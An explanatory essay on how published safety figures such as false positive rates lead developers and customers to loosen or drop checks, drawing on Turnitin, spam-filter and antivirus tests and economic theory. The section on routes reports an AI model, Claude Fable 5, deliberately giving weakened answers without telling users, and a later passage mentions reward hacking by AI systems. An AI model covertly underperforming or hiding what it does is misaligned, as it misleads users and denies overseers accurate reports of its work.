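# How publicly advertised safety metrics shape which safety checks get switched off

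## What does a headline safety figure measure, and what does it leave out?

Companies that filter spam, moderate social media or sell AI models often describe their safeguards with one number, such as a false positive rate below 1% or a high score on a safety benchmark. A headline figure is a single number of this kind that the maker of a safety system publishes or advertises. A check is any safeguard that can block, flag or delay something, such as an automatic filter, a hospital alarm or a person who has to approve a payment. Most headline figures count only one kind of mistake, so a company can improve them by weakening a check instead of building a better one. A weakened check covers fewer things, needs stronger evidence before it acts, or no longer runs at all. It makes fewer of the mistakes that the figure counts, but it also lets more harm through, and often nobody counts that harm.

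Turnitin (2023), whose software screens student essays, described a small case of this seven weeks after launching a detector for AI-written text. Teachers were worried about false positives, meaning human work that the detector flags as AI-written. Turnitin ran the detector on 800,000 pieces of academic writing from before ChatGPT and found more false positives among documents it judged to be less than 20% AI-written. It added an asterisk to those scores to mark them as less reliable, and raised the minimum document length from 150 words to 300. It then gave a false positive rate of less than 1% for documents scoring over 20%. The column *Detecting AI may be impossible. That's a big problem for teachers* pointed out that the company gave no error rate for the rest.

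Teachers had also told Turnitin that they did not want it to hide low scores, but it began doing so on 8 July 2024, again to avoid false positives, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide. An essay that scores 15% now gets an asterisk instead of a number and highlighted text, and a 200-word answer gets no assessment. The "less than 1%" figure does not count any AI writing missed in either case. Turnitin's vice-president Josh Johnston said in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) that the company accepts missing some AI text to limit unfounded accusations.

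### Four outcomes and three rates

A check can block a harmful item or let it through, and it can block a harmless item or let it through. Two of these four outcomes are mistakes. Blocking or flagging a harmless item is a false positive, and letting a harmful one through is a miss, or false negative. The usual rates divide these counts by different totals:

- false positive rate = harmless items blocked ÷ all harmless items
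- miss rate = harmful items let through ÷ all harmful items
- precision = harmful items blocked ÷ all items blocked

Research papers often report recall, which is one minus the miss rate.

Turnitin also published a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%, which it defined as the share of highlighted sentences that are human-written. That corresponds to a precision of about 96%. The document-level rate of under 1% is a share of all human-written documents, so the two rates can't be compared directly even though they have the same name.

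Most automatic checks give each item a score and act when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives and more misses, and the price of each step changes along the way. Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Cutting the miss rate from 0.3% to 0.2% might raise the false positive rate only from 0.3% to 0.42%, while a further cut to 0.1% might push it to 2%. Gmail's developers chose a point on this curve on purpose, Bursztein writes: a false positive rate of 0.05% at the expense of a miss rate of 0.1%, because users mind losing a real email more than deleting some spam. (Even "positive" needs a second look. In the same article Bursztein discusses a system that decides whether to give someone back a locked account, and there a false positive is a hacker who gets in.)

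### A check at two settings, and switched off

Suppose an AI model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. At setting A, its filter has a false positive rate of 2% and a miss rate of 10%, so it wrongly blocks 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless requests and stops 900 of the harmful ones. Its precision, the share of blocked requests that are harmful, is 900 ÷ 20,880, or about 4%. Setting B has a higher threshold for blocking, with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 50%.

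| | Setting A | Setting B | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 19,980 | 999 | 0 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 900 | 500 | 0 |
| Harmful requests let through | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 4.3% | 33.4% | undefined |
| Mistakes of both kinds | 20,080 | 1,499 | 1,000 |

A company that moves from filter A to filter B can truthfully advertise "95% fewer false positives" and an almost eightfold rise in precision. Neither figure shows that five times as many harmful requests now get through. Counting both kinds of mistake together is even more misleading. By that measure the best option is to turn the filter off, which gives the right result 99.9% of the time because 99.9% of requests are harmless.

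B may still be the right choice. Switching to it spares 18,981 harmless requests and lets through 400 more harmful ones, which is about 47 fewer false blocks for each extra miss. That looks like a good trade-off if the harmful requests are for spam, but probably not if they are for nerve agents. Going from B to no filter would prevent only two false blocks per extra miss. "95% fewer false positives" could describe a good trade-off, a bad one, or a better filter that reduced both kinds of mistake. A reader needs at least the miss rate to tell these apart.

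Filters on the market differ in much the same way as A and B. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four guardrails, separate models that screen what people send to a chatbot, on 1,100 dangerous medical queries and 1,000 harmless clinical questions. OpenAI's moderation filter wrongly blocked only 0.2% of the harmless questions, but it caught only 46% of the dangerous queries. The other three caught roughly 95% or more of the dangerous queries and wrongly blocked between 3.8% and 7.4% of the harmless questions. The OpenAI filter would therefore rank first in an advertisement that gave only false positive rates and last in one that gave only catch rates.

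### Base rates

Setting A catches nine harmful requests in ten, and yet about 96% of what it blocks is harmless. The reason is the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful before any check acts. Here it is one in a thousand, so a small slice of an enormous harmless pile outweighs most of a tiny harmful one. With base rate b, false positive rate f and miss rate m:

precision = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

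The same filter at the same setting would have a precision of 83% if one request in ten were harmful, but less than 0.5% if one in ten thousand were.

A filter's precision on a test depends on the test's share of unsafe examples. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a large benchmark for guardrails with a balanced mix of safe and unsafe examples. That is a sensible way to build a test, but on a half-and-half mix the same filter at setting A would have a precision of about 98%, compared with 4% on the million requests above.

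A low error rate can also affect a large number of people. By 14 May 2023, Turnitin's detector had processed 38.5 million submissions. If students wrote 30 million of those without any AI, a false positive rate of 1%, the ceiling Turnitin gave, would mean 300,000 wrongly flagged papers. The detector scored about 3.7 million submissions above 20%, so roughly one flag in twelve would be false. The true rate may be well under 1%, and 30 million is a guess, but a total close to 300,000 would be consistent with Turnitin's figure of "less than 1%".

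### What "zero false positives" means

No test can show that a rate is exactly zero. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives in n harmless items is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a run of n items with no false positives is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 3/n. This rule works for n above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their own operations.

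A filter that wrongly blocks none of 1,000 harmless test requests could therefore have a true false-block rate of 0.3%. On the 999,000 harmless requests in the example, that would be nearly 3,000 false blocks, three times as many as setting B makes. With smaller tests, the true rate could be much higher. Times Higher Education reported on a study of 81 essays in which Turnitin flagged none of the wholly human-written ones. Even if people had written all 81, the true false positive rate could be 3.7%. Some of the essays were partly or wholly AI-written, so the upper limit is higher still.

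A safety figure depends on how errors are detected as well as on the size of the test. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a report of zero harms to ask how thorough the detection methods were. A filter's false positive is counted only if somebody reviews the blocked item or the person behind it complains.

A zero can also come from a filter that hardly acts. Kang and colleagues tried 19 guardrails on requests about legal work that they built from American Bar Association policy. Nine had a false positive rate of 0.000. One of these nine, LLM Guard, caught 47% of the unsafe requests. Five caught none at all, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and both versions of Google's ShieldGemma, so on these requests they did no more than a filter that was off. "Zero false positives" was true of all nine. (The rates in that test move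 in steps of about half a percentage point, which implies a little under 200 harmless requests. By the 3/n rule the zeros would allow a true rate of about 1.6%.)

### The common figures and their gaps

Companies publish several other kinds of number, and each has its own blind side.

- **False positive rate.** It leaves out misses entirely. It also depends on which harmless items the testers picked: Li and colleagues took theirs from medical licensing exam questions, and worried patients do not write like examiners.

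- **Count of mistakes.** Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) estimates how many harmless posts the company wrongly removed from Facebook and Instagram, by combining the number of removals with the share that were mistaken. Meta notes that acting on more content raises the count even when precision holds steady. The reverse follows. At 91% precision, 10 million removals contain 900,000 mistakes and 5 million contain 450,000, so a platform can halve its mistakes by doing half the work.

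- **Precision.** Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. As Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains, the company estimates this by reviewing samples of content that it acted on, so a harmful post that stayed up can never enter the sample. A platform that removed only the most blatant posts would probably score very well. Meta does also publish prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking content, which reflects misses, but as a separate number for each policy area.

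- **Refusal rate.** This is the share of requests that an AI model declines. Without knowing which requests were harmful, nobody can tell whether a fall means less over-refusal (declining harmless requests) or more help for people with bad intentions.

- **Share found proactively.** *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*, an independent dataset of Meta's figures, describes this as the share of violating content that the company caught before a user reported it. Harm that neither the company nor any user noticed is missing from both halves of the fraction. If a platform finds 90 bad posts itself and users report 10 more, the figure is 90%, whether nothing else is out there or another 900 posts are.

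- **Benchmark score.** An average can bury a single terrible category. In the test by Li and colleagues, the chatbot Grok-4.3 gave unsafe answers to 8.7% of dangerous medical queries overall, but to 75.5% of those that dressed up chemical or biological weapons as medicine. That one category, a tenth of the test, accounts for most of its failures. Scores also travel badly between subjects: the smaller ShieldGemma, which caught about 95% of the dangerous medical queries, caught none of the unsafe legal ones. And the tested settings may differ from the shipped configuration, the one that ordinary users get.

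Figures that count only harm leave out whether a chatbot still gives useful answers. When Li and colleagues put Meta's Llama-Guard-3-1B filter in front of a Llama chatbot, the filter blocked nearly everything. Unsafe answers fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the chatbot's score for giving safe and useful guidance also fell, from 96.2 to 1.3.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Readers can misread an incomplete number, but the larger worry is that people change what they do once a number becomes a goal. This effect is usually described by Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which states that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (Goodhart 2006). Goodhart first said this in 1975 about central banks, whose chosen monetary targets had broken down more badly than other measures. In a recollection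 reproduced in *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line.

Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell set out in the same decade, also covers damage to the process being measured. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples is the share of crimes that police solve. Burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed.

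For a spam filter, Goodhart's law would mean that a low false positive rate no longer indicates a good filter, while Campbell's law would mean that the filter itself gets worse. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and neither law can prove that a particular figure weakened a particular check.

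## How can publishing a figure lead a developer to weaken a check?

Goodhart and Campbell described a general tendency and were not writing about filters. A published number can weaken a check only if someone makes a decision about that check with the number in mind. This can happen in at least six ways. The developer changes something in the first five, and the customer does in the last.

### Six routes

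The simplest way to weaken a check is to raise its threshold, as Turnitin did when it stopped showing scores below 20%. According to Turnitin's product guide, the advertised false positive rate also shapes the detector itself. Before each update, the company runs the detector on more than 700,000 papers written before ChatGPT and adjusts the model to keep the rate under 1%. As a result, a document that scores 50% could actually be 65% AI-written.

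A developer can also narrow a check so that it no longer covers certain topics. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the AI company Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules of the filter that screens biology questions to its model Claude Fable 5, adding detailed exemptions for benign uses. Fallbacks, in which the system hands a flagged request to a less capable model, dropped by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic gave no miss rate for the old filter or the new one.

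Removing or replacing a layer of checking is a bigger step. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to rely by default on users to approve its actions. Since August 2026, an automatic classifier has made most of those decisions on several of the company's paid plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with a test in which the classifier caught 89% of dangerous commands and paid human testers caught 13.6%. If those results carry over to ordinary use, the new check is stronger. A developer with a worse classifier could make the same change and advertise only how many interruptions it saved.

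A developer can also test one configuration and ship another. Three testing labs accused the Chinese antivirus company Qihoo 360 of doing this, according to The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015). The company denied it, as the South China Morning Post reported in *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. Nursing homes do something similar with their care. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that homes responded strongly to a central quality inspection, and that nearly all of the response stopped as soon as the inspection ended. The ratings still carried some information, because patients admitted to higher-rated homes were less likely to die.

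A developer can also replace an intervention that the published figure counts with one that it does not. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that when the model launched in June 2026, it gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about AI development without telling the user. A refusal rate would count these as ordinary answers. Anthropic did not present the measure as a way to lower its refusal rate, but it produces a lower rate than openly refusing those requests would.

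Customers may respond to a published figure by turning the check off. Turnitin advertised a 1% false positive rate for its AI detector to reassure teachers, but two universities used the figure to argue for dropping the detector. Vanderbilt University disabled it in August 2023. In *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), the university multiplied the rate by the 75,000 papers it had submitted in 2022 and got about 750 wrongly labelled papers. Washington State University did the same calculation with 148,547 assessments and got almost 1,485, as its vice provost Bill Davis (2026) explained in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*. Both results are somewhat too high for a 1% rate because they treat every paper as human-written. Neither university estimated how much AI writing the detector had caught.

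### The incentive in numbers

Suppose a developer chooses the setting whose mistakes do it the least total harm, counting each miss as 100 units and each false positive as 1. In the earlier example, setting A made 19,980 false positives and 100 misses, setting B made 999 false positives and 500 misses, and switching the filter off resulted in 1,000 misses and no false positives. Setting A has the lowest total of the three, at 100 × 100 + 19,980 × 1 = 29,980 units.

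Now the developer starts to advertise its false positive rate. Each false positive costs more than before, because it also spoils the advertisement.

| Cost of a miss | Cost of a false positive | Setting A | Setting B | Switched off | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 29,980 | 50,999 | 100,000 | A |
| 100 | 3 | 69,940 | 52,997 | 100,000 | B |
| 100 | 60 | 1,208,800 | 109,940 | 100,000 | Off |
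| 150 | 3 | 74,940 | 77,997 | 150,000 | A |

Moving from A to B avoids 18,981 false positives but adds 400 misses, a loss of 40,000 units. The move is worthwhile once the loss from each false positive exceeds 40,000 ÷ 18,981, or about 2.1 units. Switching the filter off avoids the last 999 false positives but adds another 500 misses, so it is worthwhile only if that loss exceeds 50,000 ÷ 999, or about 50 units. Publicity could easily double the loss from a false positive, but a fiftyfold rise is much harder to imagine, so on these numbers a developer is far more likely to loosen the filter than to switch it off.

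Which setting is cheapest depends only on the ratio between the two costs. Setting A is cheapest as long as a miss costs at least 48 times as much as a false positive. Publishing the miss rate as well raises the cost of a miss, which pushes the developer back toward A. In the last row of the table, the developer advertises both rates. A false positive still costs 3 units, but a miss now costs 150, or 50 times as much, so A is cheapest again.

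Meta publishes an estimate of how much rule-breaking content people see. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), it said that violent and graphic content had become more prevalent on Facebook because of changes it had made to reduce mistakes, and that it had since taken steps against the increase. Without the prevalence estimate, outsiders would have seen only the fall in mistakes.

The ratio can also be low before anyone advertises a figure. A false positive usually affects a customer, who notices and complains, while a miss may hurt a stranger who has never heard of the filter. If the developer bears only 40 of the 100 units of loss from a miss, setting B minimizes its own losses from the start.

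Advertising a false positive rate also makes a better filter more valuable to the developer. A filter with B's false positive rate of 0.1% and A's miss rate of 10% would beat all three options in every row of the table. If each false positive counts as 1 unit of loss, building this filter would reduce the developer's total loss by 18,981 units compared with the best existing setting. At 3 units, the reduction would be 40,000. But a developer can raise a threshold in an afternoon, while Anthropic needed several weeks to rewrite the rules of its biology filter and retrain it.

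### The multitask result

The arithmetic treats a filter as having three settings, but much of what a filter requires is people's time. A well-known result in economics describes how people divide their time when only some of their work is rewarded. Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The model works as follows.

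1. A worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. Call the amounts t₁ and t₂. The personal cost to the worker, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total, and beyond a certain point each extra hour is harder than the one before.
2. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured output. It can pay no bonus for the other task, because it has nothing to base one on.
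3. An extra hour is equally tiring whichever task the worker spends it on. It earns a bonus on the measured task and nothing on the other. With any α above zero, the worker therefore puts all the effort into the measured task.
4. If the unmeasured task is essential, so that the job is worthless without it, the employer does best to set α at zero and pay a fixed wage. The worker then has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the employer asks.

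Holmström and Milgrom proved this for a building contractor when the homeowner can measure punctuality but not attention to detail. The result holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, but it depends on pay that rises in a straight line with measured output and on a contractor who will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. The all-or-nothing outcome also requires the two tasks to compete fully for the same hours. If they compete only partly, a bonus for the measured task draws some effort away from the other, and the best bonus is smaller. If work on one task makes the other easier, that bonus can help both.

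Work on a filter includes both kinds. Tuning a threshold trades one mistake against the other, while collecting better training data can reduce both. To apply the model, think of the developer as the worker and its customers as the employer. Avoiding false positives is the measured task, catching harm is the unmeasured one, and sales and good press take the place of the bonus. (*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the same theorem to AI systems themselves, with the AI as the worker.)

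Holmström (2016) argued in his Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that the wish to impress a boss distorts effort in much the same way as a bonus, because some kinds of performance are easier to see than others. A key performance indicator can change what employees do even without much money attached, since employees learn from it what management wants. An advertised false positive rate would be an obvious candidate for such an indicator inside the company.

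The best evidence that publicity alone can have this effect comes from American nursing homes. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, studied what happened when a mandatory scheme began publishing report cards on them. Scores improved on the qualities the report cards covered and got worse on those they left out. Lu found no sign that the homes had cut the resources they put into quality, which suggests that they had moved effort from the unreported qualities to the reported ones. Customers had also begun to respond to the published scores, so the homes had a commercial reason to do this. Nursing homes are very different from spam filters, but this is one of the few studies that compare published and unpublished qualities within the same business.

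Holmström concluded from the theory that an employer can encourage work on a hard-to-measure task by rewarding it directly, even if the available measure is poor, or by rewarding the competing task less. For a filter, that would mean publishing a rough miss rate or publicizing the false positive rate less.

### What holds the effect back

Reputation is the most obvious restraint, though it tends to work late. Holmström uses protecting a firm's reputation as his example of a hard-to-measure task. The American bank Wells Fargo measured its managers' performance daily, and some of them opened accounts for customers without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it then paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström thinks the damage to its reputation cost far more. Anthropic felt the same pressure much sooner. After it disclosed the hidden limits on Fable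 5 in a 319-page technical document, researchers and developers objected within hours, and by the next day the company had apologised and agreed to make the limits visible, Goldman reported. Both cases depended on somebody finding out, but a missed harmful request often leaves nothing for a journalist or a customer to find.

Liability has the same weakness. A single lawsuit could make a miss cost thousands of times as much as a false positive, but only if the victim can trace the harm back to the filter. Holmström thinks pressure for measurable exploration results was probably one cause of the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Delaying a repair to a backup system looks nearly harmless at the time, and legal liability after the spill came too late to change that.

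Staff may care about the unmeasured task. Holmström and Milgrom assumed that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus for it. In the simplest version of their model, the worker enjoys a certain amount of work but has no favourite task, so even the smallest bonus makes them favour the rewarded one. Engineers who worry about helping someone build a biological weapon do have a preference, and a reward for fewer false positives would have to outweigh that worry. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It expected many false positives and annoyed users, but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

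### Other reasons to weaken a check

People may also weaken a check for reasons unrelated to a published figure. Checks cause delay, annoy people, and cost money for human reviewers or computing power. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed altogether. Those users had no false positive rate to advertise. A platform may also drop a moderation rule because a new government dislikes it, whatever the rule's error rate.

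A better classifier is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. A crude filter needs a wide safety margin, so it blocks many requests that are very probably harmless in order to catch the harmful ones near them. A more accurate filter can catch just as much with a narrower margin. Anthropic explains the 85% fall in biology fallbacks this way, and says it verified that the new filter still generally acts on harmful requests. But a weaker filter could produce the same fall, and outsiders can't tell which happened from the figure alone. At setting A the example filter blocks 20,880 requests, 900 of them harmful. An 85% cut would leave 3,132 blocked requests, which could include all 900 of the harmful ones or hardly any.

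### Three tests of cause

Three questions help to separate the influence of a published figure from these other causes.

1. Did the figure, or the plan to publish it, come before the change? If the developer loosened the check first and noticed the flattering number afterwards, the number can't have been the cause. Outsiders usually know only the date of publication, and the plan may be months older.
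2. Did the people who made the decision cite the figure? An internal memo is good evidence. A public announcement is weaker, since a company can decide for one reason and then pick whichever number sells the decision best.
3. Would the change have happened without publicity? This is the most important question and the hardest to answer. It helps to have a similar check with no advertised figure, or a comparison like Lu's between published and unpublished qualities before and after a known date.

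The evidence from Turnitin is good on the first two questions. The company was advertising a false positive rate of 1% when the detector launched in April 2023, more than a year before it hid the low scores, and its guide gives that rate as the reason for accepting that some AI text is missed. The third question remains open, because a false accusation harms a student and embarrasses a university whether or not anyone advertises an error rate. A cautious company might have made the same choice without publishing one.

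The universities that dropped the detector cited the 1% figure in their explanations, but Vanderbilt and Washington State might have dropped it even if they had never seen that figure. Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin would not say how the detector worked, and it worried about privacy and bias against non-native English speakers. At Washington State, according to Davis, a third of the misconduct hearings over AI use between 2023 and 2025 had cleared the student because the accuser had no evidence except a detector's output.

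## What happened to filters sold on almost no false positives?

Makers of spam filters and antivirus software advertised low false positive rates before Turnitin did, and have done so for more than twenty years. Independent laboratories have tested many of these products on both harmful and harmless items, so it is easier to study what they miss than what Turnitin misses.

### Graham's spam filter

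The programmer Paul Graham made an early claim of this kind in *A Plan for Spam* (2002), which reported that a filter missed fewer than 5 in every 1,000 spam emails and had 0 false positives. The filter used about 4,000 spam emails and 4,000 legitimate ones to calculate, for each word, the probability that an email containing it was spam. For each new email, it combined the probabilities of the 15 words furthest from 50% and blocked the email if the result was above 90%.

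Graham thought that for most users, losing a legitimate email was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam one. The danger also grows as a filter improves, because people stop checking what it has caught. Graham therefore made the filter count every appearance of a word in legitimate email twice. A word that occurs 200 times in the spam and 40 times in the legitimate email would normally have a spam probability of 200 ÷ 240, or 83%. Double counting lowers this to 200 ÷ 280, or 71%. This makes the filter less likely to block any given email, so it probably lets through a little more spam.

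The 90% cut-off fits the same view of the harm. If a false positive costs ten times as much as a miss, blocking an email is worthwhile only when the chance that it is spam exceeds 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. (Graham does not give this reason, and thought the exact cut-off hardly mattered because few emails scored anywhere near the middle.)

A few months after the claim of zero false positives, *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) reported five in about 7,740 legitimate emails, or 0.06%. This is consistent with the earlier result, since by the 3/n rule, zero false positives in 4,000 emails is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.075%. Graham did not trust the new number either. It excluded four blocked emails that were hard to classify, including two that had arrived because somebody mistyped an address. Counting all four would have almost doubled the rate.

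One of the five false positives was a side effect of an improvement. The new version treated a word in capitals as different from the same word in lower case, which helped it recognise spam but also made it block an email from Egypt written entirely in capitals. Over the latest month, the filter had missed only 4 of about 1,750 spam emails, less than half the earlier miss rate.

Graham saw the catch rate as a measure of performance that a developer can keep improving, and a false positive as more like a bug that the developer can find and fix individually. If he is right, a filter can get close to zero false positives without letting through much more spam.

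Publishing a figure of zero false positives does not seem to have weakened this filter. Graham biased it against false positives before publishing anything, because of the harm they do, and later replaced it with a filter that caught more spam but produced some false positives. He also had no large market to impress. The figures came from one person's email, and in *Plan for Spam FAQ* Graham worried that this email might be unusually easy to filter.

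### Virus Bulletin's spam awards

Companies that sell filters usually rely on outside tests, such as those that the British firm Virus Bulletin has run on spam filters since 2009. After the test of June 2024, for example, Foucha, in *Sophos Email awarded VBSpam+ certification*, announced that the filter made by the security company Sophos had achieved "zero false positives". Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam methodology* gives the current scoring rule:

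final score = spam catch rate − 5 × false positive rate

A filter needs at least 98 points to earn the basic award. To earn the higher award, VBSpam+, it must catch 99.5% of the spam and block no legitimate email, apart from a small allowance for newsletters. Both awards also limit how long the filter may delay email.

A weight of five penalises false positives more heavily than Graham's ten because it applies to rates, and the test contains far more spam than legitimate email. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes the latest round, which used 97,781 spam emails, 1,177 ordinary legitimate ones and 53 newsletters. One wrongly blocked email lowered a filter's score by 0.42 points, as much as 412 missed spam emails did. A company that cared only about its score should have accepted up to 411 extra misses to avoid one false positive.

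The incentive is stronger for the VBSpam+ award. A single false positive disqualifies a filter, however much spam it catches. Bitdefender's filter missed about 18 spam emails and could have missed 488 and still earned the award.

At least two companies have loosened a filter between tests. In *Anti-spam comparative review September 2009*, Grooten (2009) gave Fortinet's FortiMail a Silver award and gave no award to SPAMfighter, which had blocked too many legitimate emails. Two months later, *Anti-spam comparative review* (Grooten, 2009) reported that both had returned with less strict settings. FortiMail rose to Platinum, the top level, and SPAMfighter won Gold. A McAfee appliance had the same set-up in both tests, which makes it a useful comparison.

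| | Settings in the second test | Legitimate emails blocked, September | Legitimate emails blocked, November | Spam missed, September | Spam missed, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FortiMail | Loosened | 28 of 1,275 | 1 of 2,121 | 0.96% | 1.53% |
| SPAMfighter | Loosened | 39 of 1,275 | 14 of 2,121 | 1.97% | 2.78% |
| McAfee appliance | Unchanged | 3 of 1,275 | 4 of 2,121 | 0.61% | 1.25% |

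Both loosened filters missed a larger share of the spam than before. The new settings may not be the cause, because the miss rate of the McAfee appliance in the last row doubled with no change at all. The spam itself had probably become harder to catch. FortiMail's miss rate rose slightly less than McAfee's. One result does hint that loosening let more spam through. On the spam sent to Virus Bulletin's own addresses, FortiMail had caught more than any of the other eleven products in September, but in November it came ninth out of fourteen.

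The fall in false positives is also hard to interpret because both the test and some of the filters had changed between the tests. Grooten had removed legitimate senders who often write about spam and malware, since filters tend to block their emails. Fortinet had upgraded FortiMail's firmware to keep the catch rate high. SPAMfighter's developers had solved some network problems and switched on a feature that holds doubtful emails and scans them again later, which delays some legitimate ones.

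Fortinet's case meets the three tests of cause fairly well. The published scores came before the change, and Grooten mentions that false positives had kept FortiMail from a higher award. But this is Grooten's account, not Fortinet's, and customers who lose emails want fewer false positives regardless of awards. Fortinet may also have loosened the filter only on the machine being tested. Companies still normally configure their own products for Virus Bulletin's spam test, and although they can use only publicly available features, they don't have to publish their settings.

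Other companies reduced false positives while still catching almost as much spam, much as Graham's comparison with bugs would suggest. BitDefender's filter had been too quick to block legitimate emails from countries that use other character sets. After its developers fixed this, its false positive rate dropped considerably and it still caught 98.7% of the spam. The British company Giacom halved the false positive rate of its MessageStream filter by changing some settings, with hardly any effect on the catch rate.

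Virus Bulletin's formula also penalises filters that miss too much spam. At the start of 2010 the firm subtracted three times the false positive rate from the spam catch rate and set the pass mark at 96. In that test, Grooten (2010), in *VBSpam comparative review*, found that Kaspersky's filter had blocked 2 of 2,811 legitimate emails, fewer than any other complete product. It was the only product to miss the award, because it let through 4% of the spam, while BitDefender passed with 17 false positives.

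That ranking depends on the weight. With a weight above about 4.1, Kaspersky would have scored higher than BitDefender, and by the time of Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review September 2012* (2012) the weight was five. The weight is a judgement about how bad it is to lose an email, and no test can determine what it should be.

The newest results show little sign that companies are reaching zero false positives by letting more spam through. Eight of the eleven products in the June 2026 report won the VBSpam+ award, and they missed between 12 and about 100 spam emails each, far fewer than the award allows. The free version of the filter Rspamd blocked the most legitimate emails, 39, and also caught the least spam, 68%.

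Coro Email Security came to miss less spam and block fewer legitimate emails. According to Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025), it caught 99.758% of the spam in its first test but narrowly missed the basic award because it blocked 0.38% of legitimate emails. Six months later it blocked no legitimate emails and missed 0.08% of spam, down from 0.24%. Products differ so much in quality that any trade-off between the two errors is hard to see.

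The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. A filter with no false positives on the June test's 1,177 legitimate emails could still have a true false positive rate as high as 0.25%. The developers of the free filter SpamAssassin tuned its scores to produce about one false positive in 2,500 legitimate emails, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file*. A filter with that rate would have a 62% chance of producing no false positives in the June test. Conversely, Microsoft's *Why you need large data sets to measure yourself effectively* warns that in a sample of under 2,500 emails, one random false positive can make a filter look really bad.

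Virus Bulletin also publishes nothing about half of the products it tested in that round, because they took part privately. A company can't make a public test private after a bad result, but one that expects a bad result can choose a private test from the start.

### The VB100 award for antivirus software

To earn Virus Bulletin's VB100 award, antivirus software once had to detect everything on the WildList, a list of malware in circulation, and raise no false alarms on a collection of clean files (Virus Bulletin, *VB100 Procedures*). False alarms often decided the result. In June 2011, 11 of 43 products failed, and *Latest VB100 results on Windows Server 2008* (Jacob, 2011) reported that false alarms were the reason in most cases. Companies that passed advertised it. ESET, a Slovak antivirus company, boasted of a consistent record of 0 false positives in the test since June 2002.

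These rules gave companies a reason to neglect malware that was not on the list. Virus Bulletin announced in advance which edition of the WildList it would use, so a company could make sure its product recognised every item. Broader checks for unfamiliar malware might raise a false alarm and lose the award, and they did little to help win it, so a company could gain by making them less sensitive. This is an inference from the award's rules, and no company seems to have admitted doing it. Virus Bulletin also published the results of other detection tests, which would have made such a change easier to notice.

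Virus Bulletin's definition of a false positive left another gap. It did not count cases where a product called a clean file merely suspicious or labelled it as adware. A product could annoy its users with vague warnings and still advertise a perfect record. But calling real malware suspicious did not count as detecting it, so a company could not use the same label to pass the detection half of the test.

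Virus Bulletin no longer requires zero false positives. By 2021, its *VB100 certification* allowed them on 0.01% of clean files and required 99.5% detection of the WildList. *VB100 for vendors* gives the current requirements as at most 0.05% false positives and at least 75% detection. The two detection requirements aren't comparable, because the current test uses common Windows malware and checks only whether a product can recognise the files without running them. But a product can now pass despite an occasional false alarm, so its maker has less reason to cut back its broader rules.

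### Qihoo 360 and Tencent

The test laboratories could judge only the version they received. In 2015 AV-Comparatives, AV-Test and Virus Bulletin withdrew that year's certifications from Qihoo 360. Its antivirus product had four detection engines, the components that decide whether a file is malware. One came from Bitdefender, and another, QVM, was Qihoo's own. Every version that Qihoo submitted had the Bitdefender engine on and QVM off. Users in Qihoo's main markets got the reverse, according to the laboratories' joint statement, which Graham Cluley's *Revealed* quotes.

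The laboratories' data suggested that the users' version gave considerably less protection and was also more likely to raise false alarms. Users could change the settings, but most people never do.

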